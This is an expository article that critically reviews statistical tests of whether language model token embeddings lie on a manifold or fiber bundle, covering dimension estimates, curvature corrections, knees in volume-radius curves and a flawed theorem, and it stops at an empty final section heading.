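# Statistical tests of manifold and fiber-bundle structure around language model token embeddings

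## Token embeddings, manifolds and what a test of smoothness asks

A token embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The embeddings of a whole vocabulary form a cloud of points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Much research on language models assumes, often without saying so, that this cloud lies on or near a manifold, a smooth shape with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption in their NeurIPS paper *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, using four openly available models, GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They reported that the assumption fails around particular tokens in all four, and argued that a prompt containing such a token will probably get a less stable response than an equivalent prompt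 without one.

### From text to points

Developers fix a language model's vocabulary of tokens before training, and a program splits every text into these tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are split into several, so a few tens of thousands of tokens are enough to represent any text. Each token has a number that identifies one row of a table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's embedding. The model computes everything about a text from these rows, without access to the tokens' spelling.

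GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, some 38.6 million entries in all. For Mistral-7B, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, counted 32,016 rows of 4,096 numbers, and the same for Llemma-7B. Nobody chooses the entries by hand. Training adjusts them along with the model's other parameters, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up close together. Closeness here is ordinary straight-line distance,

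$$\mathrm{dist}(x,y)=\sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2+\dots+(x_\ell-y_\ell)^2},$$

with $\ell$ = 768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for Mistral-7B.

Smoothness is not a property of isolated points, so a test of it has to assume a continuous space around them. Robinson and colleagues (2024) treat the token embeddings as samples from such a space, the token subspace, which fills the gaps between them. This space is hypothetical, because the vocabulary is complete and no more tokens can be drawn. Calling the existing ones a sample is a modelling choice. Training does not force the embeddings onto any particular kind of shape, and in their 2025 paper Robinson and colleagues see no reason in advance to suspect that the token subspace is a manifold.

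### Manifolds, edges and singular points

A manifold is a shape in which a small enough patch around any point looks like flat Euclidean space of one fixed dimension. The surface of a globe is a manifold because a map of any small district is nearly flat, and latitude and longitude are enough to locate a point on it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) calls this fixed dimension the intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the surrounding space the ambient dimension. The globe's surface has intrinsic dimension 2 and ambient dimension 3, while a helix has intrinsic dimension 1 and ambient dimension 3. If GPT-2's token subspace were a manifold, its ambient dimension would be 768, and we would have to estimate its intrinsic dimension from the points.

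A strip of paper has edges, and the patch around a point on an edge looks like half a disc, however closely one zooms in. Mathematicians call such a shape a manifold with boundary and treat manifolds without edges as a special case. An edge alone is therefore not a sign of irregularity. The "fiber bundles" in the 2025 paper, a wider class of shapes defined in a later section, may also have edges.

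A singularity is a point where no patch of a shape looks flat, however small the patch. At a cusp, the shape narrows to a sharp tip. Continuous stretching can flatten the tip of a paper cone into a disc, so a topological manifold can have such a tip. The manifolds discussed here are smooth, which rules it out because the tip stays sharp at any magnification. At a pinch point, two parts of a shape meet in a single point, as in the chain of sausages that Robinson and colleagues describe. Even a topological manifold can't have this kind of point, because removing it splits its surroundings into two pieces, which cannot happen to a disc. The dimension can also change from place to place. If an infinitely thin stick is glued to a sphere, the surroundings of a point are two-dimensional on the sphere, one-dimensional on the stick, and neither at the joint.

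The sphere with its stick is a simple stratified space, meaning one made of manifold pieces, possibly of different dimensions, joined together. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) reports that natural images and data from molecular simulations have this structure, with components of different dimensions that may intersect. Robinson and colleagues (2024) described the token subspaces of GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B as stratified spaces too. A token subspace that is not a manifold may therefore still have a good deal of structure.

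### Reach

A smooth shape can bend so tightly that a sparse cloud of points on it looks like a cloud on one that isn't smooth. The reach, which the mathematician Herbert Federer introduced in 1959, measures this tightness. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the largest distance $\tau$ such that every point closer to the shape than $\tau$ has a single nearest point on it. A sphere's reach equals its radius, since the centre is equally near to the entire surface. An infinite flat sheet, like any other convex set, has infinite reach. One can also picture the reach as the radius of the largest ball that can roll freely over the whole surface.

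Tight bends lower the reach. If it equals $\tau$, no shortest path along the surface curves more sharply than a circle of radius $\tau$. Near misses lower it as well. Bend a long wire into a horseshoe whose ends almost touch, and the reach drops to half the gap or less, however gentle the bend. Aamari and colleagues proved that for a compact manifold without boundary at least one of these causes always sets the value: either some path on the manifold has radius of curvature exactly $\tau$, or two parts of it face each other across a bottleneck of width $2\tau$. Federer's formula covers both,

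$$\tau_M=\inf_{p\neq q}\frac{\|q-p\|^2}{2\,d(q-p,\,T_pM)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ run over the manifold $M$, $T_pM$ is the flat space that touches $M$ at $p$ (the tangent space), and $d$ is the distance from the vector $q-p$ to that flat space. The fraction is the radius of the ball that touches $M$ at $p$ and passes through $q$. On a circle of radius $R$ every pair of points gives exactly $R$.

The reach is zero at the joint between sphere and stick, because the corner between them contains points that are equally near to both and arbitrarily close to the joint. The reach is also zero at pinch points. For this reason, as *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* notes, stratified spaces commonly violate the assumption of positive reach on which the theory of manifold learning relies.

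### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. The number of samples needed to recover a structure grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Machine learning works on images and text regardless, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux give the manifold hypothesis as one possible explanation, since data on a $d$-dimensional manifold have only $d$ free parameters locally.

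There are good reasons to expect some kinds of data to lie near a manifold. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, mention pictures of an object under changing light and camera angles, where physical law leaves few things free to vary. They also cite a study of 3-by-3-pixel image patches, which are points in nine dimensions but lie approximately on a Klein bottle, a two-dimensional surface. It is much less clear what would similarly constrain the embeddings of a list of word fragments.

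Researchers nevertheless rely on the hypothesis in practice. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) frames the task as estimating dimension for points on a smooth manifold. An estimator that returns one dimension for a whole dataset will also return one for the sphere with a stick, where no single number is right. Visualisation methods have the same weakness. UMAP, a popular program for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, fits a manifold to whatever data it receives. Robinson and colleagues (2025) point out that such programs find some smooth structure and do not stop with an error when the data come from something else. A separate test is therefore needed, because a tidy UMAP picture of a vocabulary is no evidence that the vocabulary lies on a manifold.

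### What a finite set of points can decide

Taken literally, the manifold hypothesis is true of every finite dataset. Binnie and colleagues note that one can always draw a smooth curve through all the points, so that the data lie on a one-dimensional manifold, or treat the points themselves as a zero-dimensional manifold. A curve through GPT-2's 50,257 embeddings would have to twist wildly and would ignore which tokens are neighbours, but the definition of a manifold allows it. A finite sample can provide evidence against the hypothesis once we restrict the manifold's shape. The natural restriction is a lower bound on the reach, which rules out both tight bends and near self-contact. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2016) imposes this bound because a manifold of low reach can look as if it fills the space around it, which makes its dimension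 hard to tell from a higher one.

Fefferman and colleagues built a test on this basis. The user fixes a dimension $d$, a maximum volume $V$, a minimum reach $\tau$ and a tolerated mean squared distance $\varepsilon$ between the data and the manifold. With high probability, the algorithm then correctly reports either that a manifold within slightly looser limits fits the data or that none within slightly stricter limits does. How much looser or stricter depends on a constant $C$, which itself depends on $d$. If a manifold fits within the looser limits but none fits within the stricter ones, either report is correct. The number of samples the test needs includes the term $V/\tau^d$. Halving the reach multiplies that term by $2^d$, which is 1,024 for a ten-dimensional manifold, so a vocabulary of fixed size is only enough to test for manifolds with fairly small volume and large reach. A more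 immediate obstacle, which Robinson and colleagues point out, is that the 2013 paper does not give the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test as it stands. Their own tests also use a specified reach, but they examine each token separately by counting its neighbours.

Under this approach, a rejection means that the data do not fit a manifold with at least the assumed reach. Robinson and colleagues give two possible explanations, a singularity or significantly high curvature. The result of Aamari and colleagues adds a third, because two gently curved sheets that pass close to each other also have low reach. Nobody knows the true reach of a token subspace, and estimating it is difficult even under good conditions. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) notes that estimators of reach remain hard to validate because data with known geometry are lacking.

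Some later papers have adopted weaker forms of the hypothesis. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that a smooth manifold approximates the data in every sufficiently small neighbourhood. A token-by-token test still bears on this assumption, because it examines neighbourhoods. One can always keep the assumption by choosing a smaller neighbourhood, but the claim is empty once the neighbourhood holds a single token. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) likewise takes the 2025 finding to count against a global manifold but not against local regularity, though its own method concerns representations of whole prompts, which the 2025 tests do not measure. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) separates its claim from that finding most clearly, by accepting the finding for the embedding table and making its claim about hidden states, the vectors that the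 model's later layers compute from a token and its context.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and many tests at once

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement precise enough to predict what data should look like. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and ten tosses give ten heads. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If only an excess of heads counts as extreme, the p-value here is 1 in 1,024, or just under 0.001. The tester chooses a threshold beforehand, called the significance level, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Robinson and colleagues used 0.001, so ten heads would have been just enough to reject the null hypothesis. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also depends on every assumption behind the prediction,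 and the figure of 1 in 1,024 assumes that the tosses don't influence one another.

For token embeddings, the null hypothesis is that the embeddings around a given token look like a sample from a smooth space with at least the assumed reach. The prediction depends on how the tokens are sampled as well as on the shape of the space, so the hypothesis may be rejected even on a perfectly smooth manifold if the density of tokens is uneven.

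A test at the 0.001 level has about a one in a thousand chance of a false rejection, which means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Testing each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens separately would therefore yield around 50 false rejections on average, even if the token subspace were smooth everywhere. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving a threshold here of about 0.00000002 per token. The Holm–Bonferroni correction is a little less severe. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with the level divided by the number of tests $m$, the next with the level divided by $m-1$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both procedures keep the chance of any false rejection below the chosen level, provided the individual p-values are accurate.

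Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true. Five heads in ten tosses do not show that a coin is fair, because a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time gives that result nearly as often. Robinson and colleagues state in their abstract that failing to reject the null hypothesis is uninformative. None of their tests rejects it for the token "#" in GPT-2, but they decline to conclude that the token's surroundings form a manifold. Too few neighbours may have been available, or an irregularity may be too small to detect. A stick much shorter than the usual gap between tokens, for example, would probably contain no tokens, and in that case no test on the embeddings could find it.

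## Estimating dimension by counting neighbours

A test of smoothness can use only the distances between tokens. The number of tokens within a given distance of a chosen token grows as that distance increases, and how fast it grows depends on the dimension of the space around the token. Robinson and colleagues (2024) used this relation to estimate dimensions in GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B. A formal test based on it followed a year later.

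### From counts to a slope

A ball of radius $r$ around a point contains everything within distance $r$ of it. In flat space of dimension $d$ its volume is

$$v=K r^d,\qquad K=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The constant $K$ is 2 on a line, $\pi$ in a plane and $4\pi/3$ in ordinary space. A manifold looks flat close up, so small balls in it obey nearly the same law. Taking logarithms gives

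$$\log v=\log K+d\log r,$$

which is a straight line with slope $d$.

We can't measure the volume of a token subspace directly, but we can count tokens instead if they are spread evenly. Each token then accounts for the same volume $M$, so if $v$ is the volume of the subspace within distance $r$ of a given token, that region contains about $v/M$ tokens. The volume–radius curve plots this count against $r$ on logarithmic axes, and its slope over a chosen range of radii is the local dimension. We don't know $M$, but it only shifts the curve up or down without changing the slope. For example, if a token has 20 neighbours within distance 1 and 160 within distance 2, doubling the radius multiplies the count by $8=2^3$, so the local dimension is 3. The estimate depends on the tokens being evenly spread because a change in their density also changes the slope. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning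 with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) trace the method to a 2005 paper on clustering.

At dimension 400, increasing the radius by 1 per cent multiplies the count by $1.01^{400}$, or about 53.5. Doubling the radius would multiply it by $2^{400}$, a number with 121 digits, so no vocabulary is large enough for us to observe a doubling. If GPT-2's embeddings followed the law exactly at this dimension, a ball holding 10 tokens would need a radius just 2.2 per cent larger to hold all 50,257. The slope therefore depends on tiny differences in distance. The law also describes small balls, but here small balls contain no neighbours to count, because even the nearest tokens are almost as far away as the rest.

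### The correction for curvature

On a curved manifold the volume of a ball departs from $Kr^d$ as the ball grows. For small $r$,

$$v=K r^d\left(1-\frac{Ric}{6(d+2)}\,r^2+O(r^4)\right),$$

where $Ric$ is the scalar curvature at the centre and $O(r^4)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $r^4$. Scalar curvature is positive on a sphere, zero on a flat sheet and negative on a saddle. On a globe of radius 1 it equals 2. A circle on that globe whose edge is a walking distance of 1 from its centre encloses an area of 2.89, about 8 per cent less than a flat disc of the same radius. The formula gives one twelfth, or 8.3 per cent. A circle on a saddle encloses more than the flat disc.

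Curvature also tilts the volume–radius curve. To leading order the slope at radius $r$ is

$$d-\frac{Ric}{3(d+2)}\,r^2,$$

so on a negatively curved manifold the slope creeps upward as the ball grows, though the dimension stays the same everywhere. A rising slope is evidence of a change in dimension only if it rises too abruptly for curvature to explain.

The formula assumes that $r$ is measured along the manifold, but distances between token embeddings are measured in straight lines through the surrounding space. Straight lines are shorter than paths along a curved manifold, so a ball of straight-line radius $r$ contains more of the manifold than a ball of radius $r$ measured along it. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line ball contains an arc of length about $2r(1+r^2/24)$, and the formula gives a scalar curvature of −3/4, although a circle's scalar curvature is 0. On the unit sphere,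 the extra area exactly cancels the effect of curvature, so the formula gives 0 instead of 2. Robinson and colleagues work through both cases in their appendix and call the circle's curvature spurious.

There is a general rule behind these examples. The mathematicians Karp and Pinsky derived the expansion that holds for straight-line balls, and *Rigidity Properties of Colding-Minicozzi Entropies* (2023) extends it to other surrounding spaces. For a manifold in flat space, it implies that the formula above returns not $Ric$ but

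$$\tfrac34\left(Ric-|A|^2\right),$$

where $|A|^2$ measures how sharply the manifold bends within the surrounding space. Bending can only lower the result. A flat sheet rolled into a tube comes out negative, even though an ant walking on it would find no curvature. *An Intrinsic Approach to Scalar-Curvature Estimation for Point Clouds* (2023) avoids the problem by first estimating distances along the manifold. It also estimates the density of points instead of assuming that it is constant.

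### Dimensions in three models

For each token, Robinson and colleagues sorted the distances to all the others and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the number of tokens within each distance against the logarithm of that distance. They used only a middle range of counts, because the smallest balls around a token hold too few others for a reliable slope, and the largest are affected by curvature and include other parts of the space. They then estimated curvature from how the data deviated from the line.

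Robinson and colleagues chose the bands after looking at the curves. They started at a count of 10 for GPT-2, but at 100 for Llemma and 150 for Mistral, because the nearest 100 to 150 neighbours of the tokens they plotted all lay at the same distance, which they suggest may be an effect of rounding. They concede that the right band "depends delicately" on the individual curve. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) show that the choice of band can change the estimates considerably. They applied the method to a model that plays a simple video game, where each "token" is a screenshot. Using neighbours at distances between 40 and 60, they got dimensions from 6 to 45, plus some zeros where there were too few neighbours. Using counts between 50 and 90, they found almost no dimensions above 21.

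The 2024 study separated numeric tokens, meaning those that contain any numeric character, from the rest:

| Model | Tokens | Number | Median dimension | Middle half of dimensions | Median curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | non-numeric | 48,563 | 498 | 384 to 566 | −63 |
| GPT-2 | numeric | 1,694 | 15.8 | 10.7 to 22.1 | −2.39 |
| Llemma-7B | non-numeric | 31,972 | 10.5 | 9.44 to 11.2 | −169 |
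| Llemma-7B | numeric | 44 | 6.84 | 4.92 to 9.07 | −170 |
| Mistral-7B | non-numeric | 31,985 | 5.64 | 5.14 to 6.07 | −5,036 |
| Mistral-7B | numeric | 31 | 2.83 | 0.51 to 5.21 | −5,693 |

In GPT-2, numeric tokens have a median dimension of about 16 in a 768-dimensional space, while the other tokens have a median of nearly 500. The non-numeric tokens fall into two groups. The smaller group has lower dimension and consists mostly of whole words, many of them connected with dates and current events. Word fragments become more common as the dimension rises. Llemma and Mistral have too few numeric tokens to support much of a comparison, and many of those tokens have a dimension of zero, which Robinson and colleagues interpret as isolation from all other tokens.

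The method did well on shapes of known dimension. With straight-line distances, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.91 to 1.03 on a circle and from 1.75 to 2.09 on a sphere. The method also recovered the three different dimensions of a ball, a disc and a circle joined together. But none of these shapes has more than three dimensions, so the results are weak evidence that an estimate of 498 is accurate. Curry and Speranzon compared several estimators on a simple two-dimensional shape and found that some overestimated the dimension in places and others underestimated it. They advise paying attention to variations in dimension and treating the absolute values with care.

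The curvature estimates are much less reliable. Robinson and colleagues conclude that all three token subspaces have significantly negative curvature, but using straight-line distances biases the estimate downward on any manifold that bends. The estimates are also very noisy. On a flat disc of radius 1/2, whose true curvature is zero, the middle half of the estimates ranged from −65 to 117. Curvature also depends on scale, so the models' estimates are not directly comparable. Doubling every coordinate would divide the curvature by four and leave the dimension unchanged, so Mistral's very large values may partly reflect shorter distances between its embeddings.

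In a companion conference paper, *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024) report the same dimensions for GPT-2 and Llemma and link them to performance. In their experiment with more than 160,000 mathematical queries, Llemma answered five times as many correctly as GPT-2. They attribute this to GPT-2's numeric tokens lying close together on a low-dimensional piece of the token subspace. Because the model's layers compute continuous functions, they argue, it will tend to treat neighbouring numbers as interchangeable.

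The experiment can't really test this hypothesis. Llemma has around 7 billion parameters to GPT-2's 125 million, and its developers optimised it for mathematics, so it should outperform GPT-2 whatever the geometry of its embeddings. Continuity is also a weak constraint, because a continuous function can still map two nearby points far apart. Dey and colleagues also take Llemma's low local dimension, compared with its 4,096 coordinates, as evidence of overfitting. But overfitting means doing better on training data than on new data, and they don't compare the two.

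### Knees in the curve

Robinson and colleagues based their case against the manifold hypothesis partly on "knees", places where the slope of a volume–radius curve changes abruptly. If a growing ball reaches a part of the space with a different dimension, the number of tokens inside it starts to grow at a different rate. They plotted the curves for the GPT-2 tokens "#", "$" and "¢", marked the knees they could see, and interpreted them as boundaries between strata, the pieces of a stratified space. They call this plot "conclusive proof" that GPT-2's token subspace is not a manifold.

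Llemma's curves showed no clear knees, so the argument relied on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Along a slice through the map, the estimated dimension was fairly uniform on one side and lower and more variable on the other. But t-SNE can also separate points that were close in the original space, so a change that is sudden along the slice may be gradual among the embeddings.

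A knee is also easy to attribute to the wrong point. Curry and Speranzon sampled points from a two-dimensional room with a one-dimensional corridor leading off it. A regular point well inside the corridor had a knee at a radius of about 0.3, because at that distance the ball around it began to include part of the room. The singular point where the corridor meets the room had a slope near 2, much like points in the room, so an estimate of local dimension would miss it. A knee in the curve for "$" may therefore reflect a region some distance from "$", and a token without a knee may still be at a singularity.

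Even a smooth manifold can produce a knee. For example, a large sheet of paper can be bent so that its two halves lie parallel, a distance $g$ apart. A ball of radius $r$ centred on one half, far from the bend, contains an area of $\pi r^2$ while $r$ is less than $g$, so the slope is 2. Once $r$ exceeds $g$, the ball also contains a disc from the other half, and the total area is $\pi(2r^2-g^2)$. The slope jumps from 2 to 4 at $r=g$ and then falls back towards 2, although the sheet is two-dimensional everywhere. A lower bound on the reach would rule out this kind of near self-contact, but the 2024 study sets no such bound.

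We also learn little from calling the token subspace stratified. Curry and colleagues proved that for almost any volume–radius curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes, some stratified space has a point with exactly that curve. They present the theorem as support for the method, since it shows that stratified spaces can account for the knees. But it also means that a single curve of this kind could hardly ever be evidence against a stratified space.

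The 2024 study's most important omission is a null hypothesis for the knees. Without one, it has no error rate for how often a sample from a manifold would produce a knee as large by chance. Even under ideal conditions, a dimension of 498 estimated from 100 neighbours has a standard error of about 50, so two stretches of one curve can have visibly different slopes on a perfectly regular manifold. Each count also includes all the tokens in the smaller balls, so a chance cluster of near neighbours bends the whole curve smoothly and can look like structure. The study does report p-values below 0.001, but these come from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which check whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution. They show that estimated dimensions differ between models and between numeric and non-numeric tokens, but none of the tests compares the data with what a manifold would produce.

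Robinson and colleagues (2025) later applied a formal test to the same three GPT-2 tokens. The test detected changes of slope for "¢" and "$" but not for "#", and the p-values for those two were above the 0.001 threshold. None of the three curves used as proof in 2024 would therefore count as a rejection by the later standard.

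## What a fiber bundle predicts about neighbour counts

We can judge whether a knee in a volume–radius curve is suspicious only if we know which knees a regular space can produce. A long, narrow strip of paper, for example, produces one. A small disc centred in the middle of the strip lies wholly inside it, so the area it covers grows as the square of the radius. Once the disc is much wider than the strip, the area it covers grows only in proportion to the radius. The slope therefore falls from 2 to 1, even though the strip is smooth everywhere.

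For this reason, Robinson and colleagues tested two hypotheses in 2025. Their manifold test rejects when the slope changes in either direction, so it can reject in the middle of a strip. Their fiber bundle test rejects only when the slope increases with radius. They based this test on a theorem about volumes in fiber bundles, from which they inferred that the slope in such a space never increases. The theorem doesn't imply this, and some simple shapes contradict it, though not always by enough to matter in practice.

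### Base and fiber

The idea comes from noisy measurement. If a phone records its position during a drive along a straight road, the readings spread over kilometres along the road and a few metres across it. Robinson and colleagues describe each such measurement as a pair, a signal and a noise value. The long-range part is the base and the short-range part is the fiber. Short-range variation need not come from noise, and they apply the same picture to noiseless data that vary on two scales.

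Their formal object is a fibered manifold with boundary, which consists of a space $T$, a base $S$ and a smooth map $p:T\to S$ that covers all of $S$. The Jacobian matrix of $p$, the table of its partial derivatives, must have rank $\dim S$ at every point, so that small movements in $T$ can move the image in every direction of $S$. The fiber over a point of $S$ is the set of points that $p$ sends there, and it has dimension $\dim T-\dim S$. In the road example, $p$ keeps the position along the road and discards the position across it.

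A textbook fiber bundle must meet a stricter condition. Every point of the base must have a region $U$ around it for which the part of $T$ above $U$ can be smoothly rearranged into a product $U\times F$, with the same fiber $F$ throughout. A Möbius strip qualifies, because it is an ordinary strip over any short stretch of its central circle. Robinson and colleagues cite the submersion theorem to argue that their rank condition already makes all the fibers equivalent. But that theorem gives a product structure only near each point of $T$, and this neighbourhood may contain only a small part of a fiber. For example, projecting a disc onto its horizontal diameter satisfies the rank condition everywhere, but the fibers are vertical chords except at the two ends, where they are single points. If $T$ is compact and has no boundary, a theorem of Charles Ehresmann guarantees the product structure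 over a region around each point of the base. The strip and the disc both have edges, so this result does not cover them.

The looser definition also adds no new shapes, because in a fibered manifold with boundary, $T$ is itself a manifold with boundary. Conversely, any manifold with boundary qualifies if we take $S=T$ and let $p$ be the identity map. The two hypotheses differ only in the slopes they are supposed to allow, although the abstract of the 2025 paper calls the fiber bundle a generalization of a manifold with boundary.

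### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns a compact manifold $T$ with boundary, a way of measuring volume on it that gives a finite total, and a fibered manifold $p:T\to S$. A smooth embedding with reach $\tau$ places $T$ in the space of token embeddings. Let $V(r)$ be the volume of the part of $T$ within straight-line distance $r$ of a token $\psi$. The theorem states that there is a radius $\rho$, which may depend on $\psi$ and lies between 0 and $\tau$, such that for small $r$

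$$V(r)=\begin{cases}O\left(r^{\dim T}\right) & \text{if } 0\le r\le\rho,\\ V(\rho)+O\left((r-\rho)^{\dim S}\right) & \text{if } r\ge\rho.\end{cases}$$

Here $O(r^k)$ is a quantity no larger than a constant times $r^k$. If we scale the total volume to 1 and tokens are evenly spread, $V(r)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn token falls within distance $r$ of $\psi$. The slope is meant to be read as $\dim T$ at small radii, where the ball extends along both base and fiber, and as $\dim S$ at larger radii.

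The proof begins with small balls. Because the embedding is smooth, its image is a manifold of dimension $\dim T$, and Robinson and colleagues apply a 1974 theorem of Alfred Gray to get the first line. Gray measures distance along the manifold, while $V(r)$ uses straight-line distance. The difference does not affect this step, because *Rigidity Properties of Colding-Minicozzi Entropies* gives an expansion for straight-line balls with the same leading power of $r$. That expansion also gives an actual growth rate at points away from the edge, which is more than the proof claims.

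The volume is harder to calculate for larger balls. *Residues of manifolds* (2020) describes the volume of a manifold inside a straight-line ball as generally very complicated to calculate. For a closed surface in ordinary space, its formula for the third coefficient already involves how the bending changes from point to point. Robinson and colleagues instead bound the volume from above. They take the part of $T$ inside the ball and add the rest of every fiber the ball touches, which can only increase the volume. The enlarged region lies above the ball's projection onto the base, which has size at most a constant times $r^{\dim S}$. So $V(r)$ is also at most a constant times $r^{\dim S}$.

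Up to this point the bound is sound. The proof then obtains the second line by "recentering" the bound on $\rho$, and this step fails whenever the base has more than one dimension. Consider a wide flat slab of half-thickness $h$, with a two-dimensional base and a one-dimensional fiber. Around a point halfway through the slab, the volume beyond $r=h$ is

$$V(r)=V(h)+2\pi h(r+h)(r-h).$$

Just past $h$, the added volume is proportional to $r-h$, so no constant times $(r-h)^2$ can stay above it. The second line would also be strange as an exact growth rate, because with a base of two or more dimensions the slope would drop to zero at $\rho$ and then climb towards $\dim S$, an increase the theorem is supposed to exclude.

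The definition of $\rho$ also needs repair. The proof defines it as the radius of the largest ball around $\psi$ that fits inside the embedded space. No ball of the surrounding space fits inside a manifold of lower dimension, so for GPT-2 any token subspace with fewer than 768 dimensions would have $\rho=0$ at every token. The natural substitute is the distance from $\psi$ to the edge of $T$. But the proof requires $\rho$ to be smaller than the reach, and this distance may not be. For example, a large sheet with a pinhole has a reach equal to the pinhole's radius, and most points on the sheet are much further than that from any edge.

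Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the second range may be missing, because it appears only when both $r$ and $\rho$ are small enough. They report that both ranges seem to occur often in the models.

### The strip

The strip shows the behaviour the theorem was meant to describe. Let its half-width be $h$ and its length unlimited, and choose a point on the centre line. The area within distance $r$ is $\pi r^2$ until the disc touches the edges at $r=h$. After that it is

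$$2\left[h\sqrt{r^2-h^2}+r^2\arcsin(h/r)\right].$$

The slope is exactly 2 up to $r=h$. It then drops steeply, to 1.82 at $1.01h$ and 1.36 at $1.2h$, and then more slowly, to 1.09 at $2h$ and 1.01 at $5h$. For large $r$ the area approaches $4hr$, the bound from the proof, which multiplies a shadow of length $2r$ by a fiber of length $2h$. Points that Robinson and colleagues sampled at random from such a strip followed the theoretical curve.

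On the centre line the slope never increases. The slab behaves in the same way, with a slope beyond $r=h$ of

$$\frac{2}{1-h^2/(3r^2)},$$

which falls steadily from 3 towards 2. In both cases the fiber has constant width and the chosen point is at its middle. A point off the centre line meets the two edges at different radii. On their conference poster, Robinson and colleagues mark two corners on the strip's curve, a sharp one and a subtle one, and a slope of 1 only as $r$ goes to infinity.

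### Slopes that rise on a regular space

In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues write that for a fiber bundle "the slopes always decrease with increasing radius", and present this as a consequence of Theorem 1. But the theorem only places two upper limits on volume, and a volume can stay below both while its slope increases with radius.

A half-line is enough to show this. Choose a point at distance $a$ from the end. The length within distance $r$ is $2r$ until the interval reaches the end, and $r+a$ afterwards, because it can then grow on one side only. The slope is 1 up to $r=a$, drops at once to 1/2, and from there equals

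$$\frac{r}{r+a}.$$

The slope rises back to 2/3 at $2a$ and 0.9 at $9a$, and it tends to 1. Yet a half-line is a manifold with boundary, with no curvature and infinite reach. The theorem requires a compact space, but a long segment gives the same lengths until the interval reaches the other end. The half-line satisfies the theorem's formula exactly, with $\rho=a$, since $r+a=2a+(r-a)$.

The rule fails even for the strip, near its edges. For a point one twentieth of the way across, the slope starts at 2, falls to 1.64 soon after the disc crosses the nearer edge, and climbs back to 1.94 before the disc reaches the farther edge. It then falls towards 1.

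### How large a rise can be

In high dimensions, a single flat edge barely changes the curve. The largest dip it can cause is 0.5 on a line, 0.36 in a plane and 0.33 in three-dimensional space, approaching about 0.29 as the dimension grows. The rise that follows is no larger than the dip. On a line, an estimate from 100 neighbours has a standard error of about 0.1, so a recovery from 0.5 to nearly 1 would be easy to see. At dimension 10 the standard error is about 1, which hides the effect. In several hundred dimensions, the radius would also have to grow several-fold for the curve to recover, but under the volume law it would grow by only a few per cent across GPT-2's whole vocabulary.

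Negative curvature also raises the slope, but it has little effect in GPT-2. The poster plots curves for three GPT-2 tokens over radii from about 3.6 to 4.0. Over that range, the median curvature and dimension that Robinson and colleagues estimated in 2024 imply a rise of about 0.13 in a slope of nearly 500.

A change in the width of the fiber is a more serious problem. For example, a flat strip could have a half-width of 0.001 up to some point, after which its edges curve away from each other along arcs of radius 1, like the bell of a trumpet. With its ends rounded off, the strip is a smooth region with reach 1, and projecting it onto its length makes it a fibered manifold with a one-dimensional base. For counts centred on the point of the centre line where the widening begins, the slope is 2 in the smallest discs, about 1.02 at radius 0.01, 1.9 at 0.1 and 2.9 at 0.5. All these radii are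 below the reach, as the poster's statement of the hypotheses requires. At radius 0.5 the slope exceeds the dimension of the region because larger discs include wider parts of the strip. If the fiber were a ten-dimensional ball instead of a segment, the slope could approach 21 in a space of dimension 11.

The trumpet resembles a shape that Robinson and colleagues use in their 2025 paper to illustrate a genuine violation. The fiber of their shape has dimension 0 in the upper part and dimension 1 in the lower, like a line that runs into a strip, and they compare the shape to noise whose dimension varies from token to token. The slope increases at one of the two points they mark on the shape but not at the other. The trumpet has a one-dimensional fiber at every point away from its rounded ends. But if tokens are spaced much more than 0.002 apart, its neck is indistinguishable from a line, and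 the counts around the start of the bell will rise much as they do in the 2025 example. An increasing slope therefore doesn't show whether a fiber gains a dimension or only gets wider.

The rule that slopes cannot increase therefore needs a narrower null hypothesis than the paper's definition provides. The rule holds around points at the middle of the fiber in flat strips and slabs of constant width, and the exceptions caused by one flat edge are too small to detect once the dimension reaches about ten. A large, abrupt increase in slope is good evidence that a point's surroundings are not this regular. It would be evidence against every fibered manifold with boundary only if the definition also limited how quickly the fiber's width can change, which a lower bound on the reach does not do.

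## The test procedure step by step

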